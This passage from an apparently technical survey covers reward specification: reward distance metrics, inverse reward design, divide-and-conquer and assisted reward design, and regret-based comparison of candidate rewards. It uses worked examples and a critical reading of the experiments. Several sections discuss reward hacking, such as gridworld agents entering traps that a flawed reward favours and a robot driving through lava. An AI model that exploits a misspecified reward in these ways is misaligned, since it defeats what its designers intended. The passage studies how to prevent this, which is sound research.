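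With equal weight on all transitions, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of 0.01. But the robot controls only the door, so the best policy under the engineer's reward is the worst under the manager's, and the loss is the full range of returns under the manager's reward. STARC averages over who is at home, so only the door's effect on reward remains, and the distance is 2, the maximum.

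A second counterexample shows the opposite error, where the EPIC distance is above zero even though the two rewards rank policies identically. Suppose one reward gives 1 when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state and stays there, and 0.01 when the action moves it to a particular other state. The other reward swaps the two amounts, and both give zero for everything else. If the action can lead to at least one of these states, policies that take it more often score higher under both rewards. If it can lead to neither, every policy scores zero under both. The rankings are therefore identical in every environment, so the positive distance can't be justified by the fact that EPIC allows for changes in the environment.

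The example against DARD has three states that follow one another in a cycle, whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible move, but on impossible moves one is 1 for the first action and the other is 1 for the second. Every policy has zero return under both rewards, so the rewards are equivalent. If the comparison gives all 18 combinations of state, action and next state equal weight, their DARD distance is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

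This example relies on comparing the rewards on impossible moves, which Skalse and colleagues do in their definition of DARD. Wulfe and colleagues used transitions sampled from the environment, where both processed rewards would be zero and the correlation would be undefined instead of misleading. The broader criticism still holds wherever actions affect the next state, because DARD's last term can then include impossible moves even when the data doesn't. Nobody has proved a bound on regret for DARD.

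### Which loss to bound

EPIC and STARC differ partly in what their distances are meant to predict. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to work whatever the environment's dynamics, and bounded the regret between the best policies for two rewards. STARC's bounds cover every pair of policies, but only in one environment.

Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's bound from best policies to every pair of policies, with a constant that works for all dynamics. The remaining difficulty is the unit of measurement. EPIC bounds the loss relative to the size of the reward, while STARC bounds it relative to the range of returns. In the door example, EPIC's bound holds because the loss is tiny compared with the rewards for customers being at home, even though the loss equals the full range of returns the robot could get.

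The range is the better unit for a designer who knows where the agent will work, because it measures the loss against what was achievable there. The case for EPIC is stronger when the designer doesn't know where the agent will work. If the robot later worked somewhere its choices affected who was at home, the part of the reward that the engineer copied correctly would dominate, and the two rewards would mostly agree. Skalse and colleagues reply that a designer can compute STARC with the new environment's dynamics. That works if the designer can sample from the new environment before deployment.

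### How well the distances tracked regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. They correlated each measure with the regret from following the best policy for one reward when the other is the true reward, divided by the range of possible returns and averaged over both directions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used VAL as its first step and the same norms. VAL gave a higher correlation than EPIC's first step in 40 of the 42 combinations of later steps.

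These environments put EPIC at a disadvantage because the procedure that generated them lets each action lead to only about five of the 32 states, so most of the transitions that EPIC scores practically never happen. Weighting transitions by their probability raises EPIC's correlation to 0.823, which closes more than half of the gap. DARD's processing reaches 0.861 with a different choice of norms, slightly above STARC's 0.856. The highest correlation overall, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that removes only shaping and so isn't a STARC distance.

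Within STARC, the correlation with VAL ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the norms, even though the theorems show that all of these distances are equivalent up to constants. The constants can evidently be large enough to affect which rewards look better. The experiment also did not test the theorems' main claim, because it measured regret between best policies instead of the worst loss over all pairs.

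On Reacher, the same researchers estimated STARC distances between hand-written rewards. The distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign flipped. The order is right, but the first distance should have been 0 and the last 2. They think noise in the estimates caused this, because summing absolute differences makes every error add to the distance. In tasks of this size, a designer could use the method to rank candidates but not to confirm that one is equivalent to the reference.

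### When the data covers few transitions

A hand-written formula can score any transition, but a manager's recorded scores cover only the transitions the manager saw. On a 10×10 board, there are at least 10,000 combinations of starting and ending cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can experience fewer than 400 transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos) shows that missing transitions distort the averages in EPIC, because its sampling formula divides each sum of rewards by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing.

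A test with eight states, a constant reward and random shaping demonstrated this. EPIC should remove the shaping, so one particular transition should always have the same value after processing, close to 0. It did when all transitions were present. When a third were missing, some shaping remained, and the transition's value varied across random shapings with a standard deviation of 2.84. With 77% missing, the standard deviation rose to 7.36.

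Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes averages over the transitions that the data contains. Let S₁ be the states that follow s′ and S₂ the states that follow s. S₃ stands for all starting states in the data and S₄ for the states that follow them, while S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. The processed reward is R(s, a, s′) plus the average of

γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)

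The first three terms resemble EPIC's and DARD's, but the four groups of states in them can have different average potentials, so some shaping would remain. The last four terms cancel this remaining shaping. The distance then comes from the correlation, as before. Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove that the difference in performance between the two rewards' policies approaches zero as the SRRD distance does.

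In tests across seven domains, from gridworlds to StarCraft II and hospital records, SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards inferred from the same agent, and larger distances between rewards from different agents, than earlier methods did. This is useful for recognising agents by their behaviour, but it doesn't show that SRRD predicts how much a designer would lose by training on the wrong reward.

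### Finding something to compare with

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used EPIC to track the rewards found by four search systems, including Eureka and RDA. On the MT10 robot-arm tasks, the systems' best rewards were 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds of search didn't bring the systems' rewards closer to the reference. Closeness also didn't predict the trained policies' benchmark scores. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on MT10 and +0.08 on MuJoCo simulations, though it reached ±0.4 on single tasks.

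So the distance separated sensible rewards from random ones but couldn't rank the sensible ones. This may be partly because the score also depends on how easily an agent learns from each reward. The comparison also used transitions from a competent policy, and EPIC can miss faults in places that such a policy avoids.

All of these distances need a second reward for comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes them as particularly suitable when the data contains ground-truth rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how a learned reward and a ground-truth reward rank whole trajectories. This avoids training a policy but still requires a ground-truth reward.

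A designer who doesn't have the intended reward has to use a stand-in, and the distance can't reveal a fault that the candidate and the stand-in share. The stand-in can be a reward fitted to a limited number of expert scores. For a system already in use, Wulfe and colleagues suggest comparing each retrained reward with the previous one, which has worked well in deployment. A large distance would be a reason to inspect, before release, the transitions where the two rewards differ. For a new task with neither scores nor a previous reward, the stand-in can be a probability distribution over the rewards the designer might have intended.

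## Inverse reward design

A designer who writes a reward usually has particular environments in mind and checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, but only for the environments the designer considered. From this evidence, the agent calculates a probability distribution over the rewards the designer might have intended. The method needs no demonstrations, but it needs a model of how designers choose rewards and a prior, which gives each possible intended reward a probability before the agent sees the written reward.

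"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour in every place Alice considered, so the robot can't conclude from her reward that she doesn't mind lava.

### From the written reward back to the intended one

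The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells on a route. Let φ be the list of feature counts for a trajectory and w the list of weights, so that the return is w·φ. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights she intended, and φ̃ the average feature counts when an agent plans with w̃ in the training environment. The designer model is

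P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

A designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it leads to in training scores well under her intended reward. The number β sets how strong this tendency is. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a very high β she almost always writes one of the best rewards for the training environment.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible intended reward w after seeing the written one:

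P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward the designer could have written, where φ describes the behaviour that reward leads to. Without Z(w), weights that give every behaviour a high score would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

Z(w) is also what makes the posterior hard to compute. There are usually infinitely many rewards to add up, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of rewards, plans with each and adds up the results. It also includes a term for w itself, which they found helpful. (The paper prints this term without the exponential, probably by mistake.) The second adds up trajectories instead of rewards:

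Z(w) ≈ (sum of exp(w·φ) over all trajectories)^β

This turns the problem into ordinary inference from demonstrations. In effect, the robot plans with the written reward in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if someone had demonstrated it β times, and infers which rewards would explain it.

### Three possible weights for lava

Suppose Alice writes 10 for the target, −1 for each dirt cell, −3 for each grass cell and 0 for lava. Her training map has two routes to the target. One crosses six dirt cells and returns 4, while the other crosses one dirt cell and three grass cells and returns 0, so the robot takes the dirt route. To keep Z simple, suppose β = 1 and half of the rewards she could have written lead to the dirt route and half to the other. If her intended weights for dirt, grass and the target are the ones she wrote, the probability that she writes a reward leading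 to the dirt route is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰), or 0.98.

Neither route crosses lava, so this probability is the same however she values lava. On the test map, the robot can either cross two dirt cells and two lava cells or go around the lava, crossing seven dirt cells. The table compares three possible lava weights with equal prior probability.

| Intended lava weight | Probability of a dirt-route reward | Posterior | Return through lava | Return going round |
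|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 1/3 | 28 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 1/3 | 8 | 3 |
| −10 | 0.98 | 1/3 | −12 | 3 |

The posterior over the lava weight is the same as the prior. The training map is more informative about grass. If Alice didn't mind grass, the grass route would return 9, and the probability of her writing a reward that leads to the dirt route would be 0.7%. The map gives no information about the size of the target's weight, because raising it to 100 adds 90 to the return of both routes and leaves the probability of her writing a reward that leads to the dirt route at 98%.

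### Planning for the bad cases

Even when it knows the posterior, a robot that maximises the average return drives through the lava, because the average is 8 through the lava and 3 going round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average return is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead samples weights from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case return. The worst case is −12 through the lava and 3 going round, so it goes round.

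A problem with worst-case planning is that the result depends on what counts as zero. If we measure every return relative to the lava route, that route scores 0 under all three weights, while going round scores −25, −5 or 15. The worst case for going round is −25, below the lava route's 0, so the robot drives through the lava.

The researchers therefore compared several reference points, and the average feature counts from training worked best. In the example, the training behaviour returns 4 under all three weights, so the worst cases become −16 and −1, and the robot goes round. They think this reference point did well because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the best choice to vary between tasks.

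"Inverse Reward Design" also compares taking the worst case once for the whole trip with taking it separately at each step. The per-step method is more cautious, since each cell gets its own worst weight, and it was much more reliable. The robot works with a limited number of sampled weights, and under the per-step method one sample with a low lava weight is enough to keep it off lava. Under the whole-trip method, a single sample would have to include the bad case for every kind of cell at once.

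### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often robots using each approximation entered a lava cell with how often a robot that took the written reward literally did.

In the first of four conditions, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In the second, it had two sensors that gave the same reading for every cell in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor lead to the same behaviour in training, so both stay in the posterior. Worst-case planning then favours a target that both sensors identify.

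The other two conditions were more realistic because nothing identified lava directly. Each cell produced a reading of 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The intended rewards in training were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample readings. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and gave each label its intended reward.

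The paper shows the results in a bar chart without stating the rates. Inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the first two conditions and did about as well with the linear reward. With the classifier, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of its three labels, so there was a good chance that at least one lava cell would be labelled a target. The robot also had to explain behaviour based on labels using a linear reward on raw readings, which made it harder to work out where the reward was uncertain.

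No human designers took part. The researchers chose the written rewards at random in the first two conditions and set the values by hand in the other two. The experiments therefore tested the inference and the planning, but not whether the designer model describes real designers.

### What the designer model gets wrong

The method can't recover an intended reward that the features can't express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described only by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum of those values would represent the true reward well.

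A more basic limitation is that the method protects against gaps in the training environment but not against mistakes that already affect behaviour there. In the delivery robot example, suppose the penalty for a breakage is either 1 or 10, with equal prior probability, and β is again 1. Suppose also that half of the rewards the engineer could have written lead to the careful policy and half to the fast one.

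In the first building, the engineer's reward leads to the fast policy, with 12 deliveries and one breakage. The probability of writing a reward that leads to this policy is 0.95 if the true penalty for a breakage is 1, and 0.0025 if it is 10. The posterior odds are therefore about 385 to 1 against the reward the manager intends, because in the model the engineer's mistake counts as evidence that the manager wants the fast policy.

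In the cramped building, where the fast policy breaks five things a day, the engineer's reward leads to the careful policy. That policy is good under either penalty, so the posterior probability is 42% for a penalty of 1 and 58% for a penalty of 10. If the robot then moves to the first building, the fast policy's worst-case return is 2 and the careful policy's is 8, so the robot stays careful. The method would therefore help an engineer who had tested only in the cramped building, but not one who had tested in the first.

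The result also depends heavily on β, the designer's assumed reliability, which can't be inferred from a single written reward. At β = 0.1, the odds in the first building are only about 1.6 to 1, down from 385 to 1, so the correct reward remains plausible. But with a low β, many absurd rewards also remain plausible, and the robot has to guard against all of them.

The rewards that experts wrote for Hungry Thirsty support the idea that a written reward may suit only some layouts. But most of the experts made the same kind of mistake, whereas in the designer model, errors are random and independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave models of systematic error, and studies with people, to future work.

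### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Even a good model of a designer will contain small errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much these errors matter when a program infers a reward from demonstrations. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted action probabilities match the demonstrator's and grows as they differ. They measured the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

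Hong and colleagues first show that, with continuous actions, a small model error can still lead to a large reward error. However small the permitted model error, there is a possible person who stays within it in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. This is true even though the recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the actions in the data. A very narrow spike in a continuous distribution hardly affects the KL divergence, but it can completely change which reward best explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because real people's biases don't line up with a data set in this way.

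The second result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become more attractive again later. If both the person and the model satisfy this, then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

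where the average is over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound. The condition fails in a simple navigation problem that they describe, but in their tests with simulated and real demonstrations, small model errors didn't lead to large reward errors.

We can apply these results to written rewards by treating writing a reward as a single action that the designer takes in the training environment. The discouraging result should carry over because weights are continuous. A designer could match the model except for a slight extra tendency to write this exact reward, and still intend something very different. Hong and colleagues studied methods that pick the single most likely reward instead of keeping a posterior, but they cite earlier work that found similar instability in Bayesian inference.

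The linear bound carries over only in part. It assumes that the data identify one best reward, whereas inverse reward design is for cases where they don't. In Alice's example, the probability doesn't change with the lava weight, so c is 0 and the bound is infinite. Errors in the designer model do no harm for that weight, because any model that depends only on behaviour in training leaves the posterior equal to the prior. The bound could still be useful for weights that the training map tests, such as the weight for grass, but only if real designers satisfy the condition.

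### The cost of caution

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good things it hasn't seen before. If the new terrain were gold worth 10 a cell, Alice's robot would still go round it and earn 3 instead of 28. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which would be serious in any environment with many unfamiliar but harmless things.

The prior determines how cautious the robot is. In the example, the robot goes around the lava only if the sampled lava weights include one below −2.5, so it drives through if the prior stops at −2. A prior that allows extremely negative weights for everything new makes the robot avoid everything new.

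The researchers expect it to be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. Here, one question about lava would be enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a theoretical reason to keep learning what the designer wants after the agent starts work. It considers a highly capable agent with a reward fixed in advance, and assumes that the designer's reward for one outcome reveals nothing about any other. To keep such an agent safe, the fixed reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here p is the highest average probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as the results of optimising an arbitrary reward get worse. If p is one in a million, the reward must contain at least a million times D bits.

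The independence assumption is very strong, since one patch of lava is much like another. The same paper extends the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, but the groups are still independent of each other. The result is relevant to inverse reward design because the posterior's only information about Alice's preferences comes from her written reward and the prior, and her answers to questions would add more.

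### Discounting rewards by disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses a milder form of caution, which lowers an action's score when there is disagreement about it. One source of disagreement is the spread σₘ among five separately initialised estimates of the action's value. The other is the spread σₕ among reward scores from three simulated human annotators. If μ is the average value estimate, the score is

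J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

In the experiments, λ was 2 and both α and β were 0.5. (This β is unrelated to the designer's reliability.) For example, an action with an average value of 8 and spreads of 0.5 and 1.5 scores 2.7, so the agent would prefer an action whose value is certain to be 5.

The main tests used gridworlds where the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 4 for entering a trap, although entering a trap was bad under the true objective. On a 10×10 board with three traps, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 runs, 93.6% less than the total of about 4,290 for DQN, a standard neural-network version of Q-learning. Another table in the paper lists 10 trap visits for the same method on the same size of board, and 141 for plain Q-learning. The paper doesn't explain why these counts differ from the first set.

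An experiment that removed parts of the method suggests that both kinds of disagreement help. Plain Q-learning averaged 16.2 trap visits, and measuring the disagreement without using it to lower scores reduced this only to 13.5. Lowering scores reduced the average to 9 when based on annotator disagreement alone, to 4 when based on disagreement in the value estimates alone, and to about 0 when based on both.

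But the simulation made the traps easy to detect. One annotator's scores had a standard deviation of 1 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so high disagreement marked the places the agent should avoid. According to the paper's formulas, all three annotators' scores were also centred on the true reward, so an agent could have learned from their average without any discounting.

It is also unclear whether the agent did its task. On the 6×6 board, it hit almost no traps, so its observed and true returns should have been nearly equal, but the paper gives an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0. The first fits a quick trip to the goal, while the second is exactly what an agent gets from 40 steps at −0.1 each if it never reaches the goal. The paper also reports the gap between the two returns as 3.2, when it is 13.1.

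The formula itself is faulty for negative values, because dividing a negative number by more than 1 moves it closer to zero. With the same spreads as before, an action worth −8 scores −2.7, so the agent would prefer it to an action known to be worth −5. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values.

Caution has a drawback here too, since the agent explored less and earned lower returns with λ above 10. Discounting for disagreement also doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If the delivery robot's annotators all thought the penalty for a breakage should be 1, the fast policy's score would not be lowered, because they would not disagree.

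### Whose uncertainty the prior describes

In inverse reward design, the prior is part of the robot, whereas *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a prior to describe the designer's uncertainty. The paper distinguishes empirical uncertainty, which is not knowing facts such as how often a fast robot breaks things, from specification uncertainty, which is not knowing which formula expresses preferences one already has. For example, the delivery robot's manager may be able to judge any day's work but not know, before working it out, what penalty per breakage matches those judgements.

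They treat all uncertainty about the reward as the second kind because they assume people could specify their preferences given enough time. This assumption may not hold for situations so unfamiliar that the designer has no preferences about them yet.

They don't use the agent's prior because a designer who gives an agent a prior makes it part of the design, so it can't also be the standard for judging the agent. For example, suppose the robot's prior rules out lava weights below −2. Under that prior, driving through the lava returns at least 4 and going round returns 3, so driving through is the right choice. If Alice's intended weight is −10, driving through actually returns −12.

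Marklund and colleagues judge an agent by its expected return, averaged over the rewards the designer might intend. They compare this with the average return if nobody deploys the agent and the average return from events unrelated to the designer's preferences. In their gridworld example, these two averages are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that averages 3.9 has lost half of the difference, which they call 0.5-catastrophic performance. A designer could use the same kind of average to compare candidate rewards before training on any of them.

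They also note that the present state of the world is evidence of people's preferences, because people have shaped it to suit themselves. If all the paths on Alice's test map bend around the lava, a prior that treats weights of 10 and −10 as equally likely leaves out that evidence.

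## Comparing candidates across environments and possible intentions

Inverse reward design treats one written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. But writing one reward that works in several environments can be slow, because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and an algorithm infers a single intended reward from all of them.

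### One reward per environment

If the designer writes rewards w̃₁ to w̃_N for environments M₁ to M_N, the probability of an intended reward w is

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M_N)

Each factor after the prior is the designer model from inverse reward design, applied to one environment. A written reward therefore affects the posterior only through the behaviour it leads to in the environment it was written for.

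For example, suppose the delivery robot works in the original office and in a warehouse. The careful policy makes 8 deliveries in either place. The fast policy makes 12 in the office and 23 in the warehouse, with one breakage in each. The engineer writes a penalty of 5 per breakage for the office, which leads to the careful policy, and a penalty of 1 for the warehouse, which leads to the fast one. The manager would approve of both results. But averaging the two penalties gives 3, which would make the robot choose the fast policy in the office.

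The table shows the rule applied to three possible intended penalties with equal prior probability. As before, β is 1 and half of the possible rewards lead to each policy.

| Intended penalty | Probability of a careful-policy reward, office | Probability of a fast-policy reward, warehouse | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 94.8% |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.6% |

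The manager's penalty of 10 is by far the most probable candidate, although the engineer never wrote it. Ratner's robot plans with the posterior average, which here is a penalty of about 9.7.

The rule multiplies the factors because it assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. If a designer repeats an error, such as scoring states instead of adding up rewards, in five environments, the rule counts it as five separate pieces of evidence, all of which mislead the robot.

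### How much time and regret it saved

Ratner and colleagues first tested the method on 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The participants used sliders to set the weights of different terrains in five gridworlds, either one gridworld at a time or all five together. In the second study, 60 participants set four weights that controlled how far a simulated robot arm stayed from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

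Averaged over the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it easier. In the gridworld study, the average ease rating was 5.49 for separate rewards and 2.35 for a single reward. Everyone in that study wrote the separate rewards first, so practice would have favoured the single reward. Applying Bayesian inference to the single rewards reduced their regret, but separate rewards still did better, so the advantage doesn't come only from the inference.

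Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so that everyone would have the same idea of success. This made the job easier than a real designer's, because participants only had to find weights that reproduced the path, whereas a designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like. They acknowledge this as a limitation.

Three follow-up studies, with 80 people each, tested when the advantage shrinks. In these studies, separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret on average.

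- Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five, the designer has to set every weight each time anyway, and with only two, the trade-off is trivial either way.
- The time saving was clear with five environments but not statistically significant with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower for all of these numbers.
- When only a few rewards produced the right path in an environment, the reduction in regret was smaller and no longer significant, because each separate reward was then hard to write.

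Those hard environments were also the most informative. If few rewards produce the right path, any reward that does is probably close to the intended one. Regret in new environments was also lower after training on the hard ones. A designer who picks easy environments may therefore learn little from them.

### Letting the system choose the next environment

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the system pick environments for the designer. It keeps a probability distribution over intended rewards and updates it whenever the designer writes or revises a reward. The revised reward can cover all the environments so far or, as in Ratner's method, only the new one. The system then chooses the next environment M by its expected information gain:

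gain(M) = H(now) − expected H(after the designer writes a reward for M)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. In Alice's example, lava weights of 10, 0 and −10 were equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The robot would learn nothing about the weights from another map without lava, so that map's gain is zero. On the map with a shortcut through lava, the shortcut is the best route if the weight is 10 or 0, and the detour is best if it is −10. If Alice reliably writes a reward that leads to the right route, two weights will remain with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. The expected entropy falls to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.67 bits, so the gain is 0.92 bits.

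The formula tends to select environments where the current reward fails, even though it has no term for failure. This is because the most informative environments are those where the remaining possible rewards lead to different behaviour.

Calculating the gain means solving 32,000 planning problems for each proposal, because He and Dragan compare 64 randomly drawn environments using 500 sampled rewards. This takes about four minutes, since their simulator can plan hundreds of trajectories at once. At the speed they report for planning one trajectory at a time, it would take about three and a half hours. They look only one proposal ahead and assume that the designer will reply with exactly the intended reward.

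*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* suggests a way to choose which pairs of trajectories people compare that takes less computation. It uses one trajectory from a reference policy and one from the best policy for the current reward, instead of searching for the most informative pair. The paper proves that this can match the regret bounds of earlier methods up to a constant factor if, among other conditions, both policies could still be optimal and comparing them is nearly as informative as comparing the most informative pair.

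### What the designers saw

He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, with two other cars and two traffic cones on the road. The reward had six weighted features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. There were about 274,000 possible arrangements of cars and cones, far too many for a designer to check. They compared their method with choosing arrangements at random and with choosing "difficult" ones, where cars and cones were closest.

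With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than either alternative over nine rounds. Planning with the average inferred reward also worked better than using the designer's latest reward directly. The environments the method proposed exposed more of the current reward's regret than the difficult environments did. In one proposed environment, the car crashed on a fairly empty road.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then wrote rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew their intended rewards, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, leaving the road and driving too slowly. Rewards written with the new method led to the fewest violations. The experts also thought the car behaved worse in the environments this method proposed than in the difficult ones, which suggests the proposals were better at revealing faults. The paper shows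 the size of these differences only in charts.

Some of the failures that the experts rated worst broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, the car narrowly missed another car. He and Dragan argue that searching for rule violations, which is common in industry, would have overlooked these cases, although they didn't include such a search in their comparison.

Showing designers a concrete situation is a good way to communicate uncertainty about a reward. A designer may not know what to do with a gain of 0.92 bits or a distribution over six weights, but can easily say whether a near miss is acceptable. The designer can also add a feature that the reward lacked, and the system will then reinterpret all the earlier rewards with that feature included.

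The system can propose only the kinds of environment it has. If none of Alice's maps contains lava, it will never propose a map with lava. He and Dragan also acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find the cases where a reward fails.

### A table of candidates and intentions

Sometimes a designer has several finished candidates and needs to pick one. In a made-up example, the delivery robot's manager might care most about speed, undamaged parcels or clear corridors. The engineer gives these intentions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, perhaps using the posterior from inverse reward design or people's rankings of the robot's behaviour. Each entry in the table is the regret from training on one candidate under one intention, as a share of the range of returns possible under that intention.

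| Candidate | Speed (0.7) | Undamaged parcels (0.2) | Clear corridors (0.1) | Expected regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Candidate A has the lowest expected regret, 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.08, while B has the lowest worst-case regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses worst-case regret to compare policies and calls the lowest achievable value "minimax regret". Its definition also covers uncertainty about the environment, so the engineer could add a column for each combination of intention and building.

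Expected regret makes sense when the probabilities have a sound basis and the designer can correct a bad choice. If a company sells the robot to hundreds of managers whose priorities actually split 70/20/10, A loses the least overall, although one customer in ten will be very unhappy with it. Worst-case regret makes more sense when the probabilities are little more than guesses, or when a loss of 60% would be irreversible. The engineer can also check how much the choice depends on the guesses. If the first two intentions keep their 7-to-2 ratio, A has the lower expected regret until the probability of the third exceeds 18%.

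Under the worst-case rule, one far-fetched intention can decide the result. Suppose the engineer adds a fourth intention with a probability of 0.001, under which B's regret is 0.70 and C's is 0.25. C then wins, even though its expected regret is by far the highest. The designer therefore still has to judge which intentions are plausible enough to include, even though the rule doesn't use probabilities.

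Regret avoids a problem that worst-case returns caused in inverse reward design, where the robot's choice depended on where the zero point of each reward was set. Adding a constant to every return under one intention raises the best possible return by the same amount, so the regret stays the same. Dividing regret by the range of returns also removes differences in scale, but it treats a loss of 60% of that range as equally bad under every intention. If blocking a corridor could delay an ambulance crew, the engineer should give that column more weight.

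A single score for each candidate would hide most of this. Three quarters of A's expected regret comes from the 10% chance that the manager cares most about clear corridors. C loses under both rules, but it is the best choice if the manager wants undamaged parcels. No candidate has a regret below 0.20 for clear corridors, so the engineer may need to write a new candidate.

### Which question to ask the manager

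The engineer can also use the table to decide what to ask the manager. If the manager said which intention was right, the engineer would choose A for speed, C for undamaged parcels or B for clear corridors, and expected regret would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. The next table shows what a single yes-or-no question would achieve.

| Is this what matters most? | Information gained | Expected regret after the answer |
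|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.88 bits | 0.025 |
| Undamaged parcels | 0.72 bits | 0.06 |
| Clear corridors | 0.47 bits | 0.04 |

Asking about speed provides the most information and reduces regret the most. Asking about undamaged parcels provides more information than asking about clear corridors but reduces regret only half as much. Information gain counts everything the engineer learns about the manager's intention, including facts that would hardly affect the choice.

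*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem for programs that learn from an expert. Once a program has learned that one action is worse than another, it may not need more information about their rewards to act well, but a criterion based on learning the reward may still favour more questions about them. An engineer choosing between finished candidates should therefore prefer environments or questions that could change which candidate they choose.

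### When there are no probabilities

Often a designer can say which intentions the evidence rules out, but not how likely the others are. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from this position. They call the set of rewards that fit all the evidence the feasible set. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option x that solves

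minimise over x: the largest loss L(r, x) for any reward r in the feasible set

The loss L depends on what the designer wants to do. For planning, x is a policy and L is its regret. The comparison uses the worst case because there is no probability distribution over the rewards.

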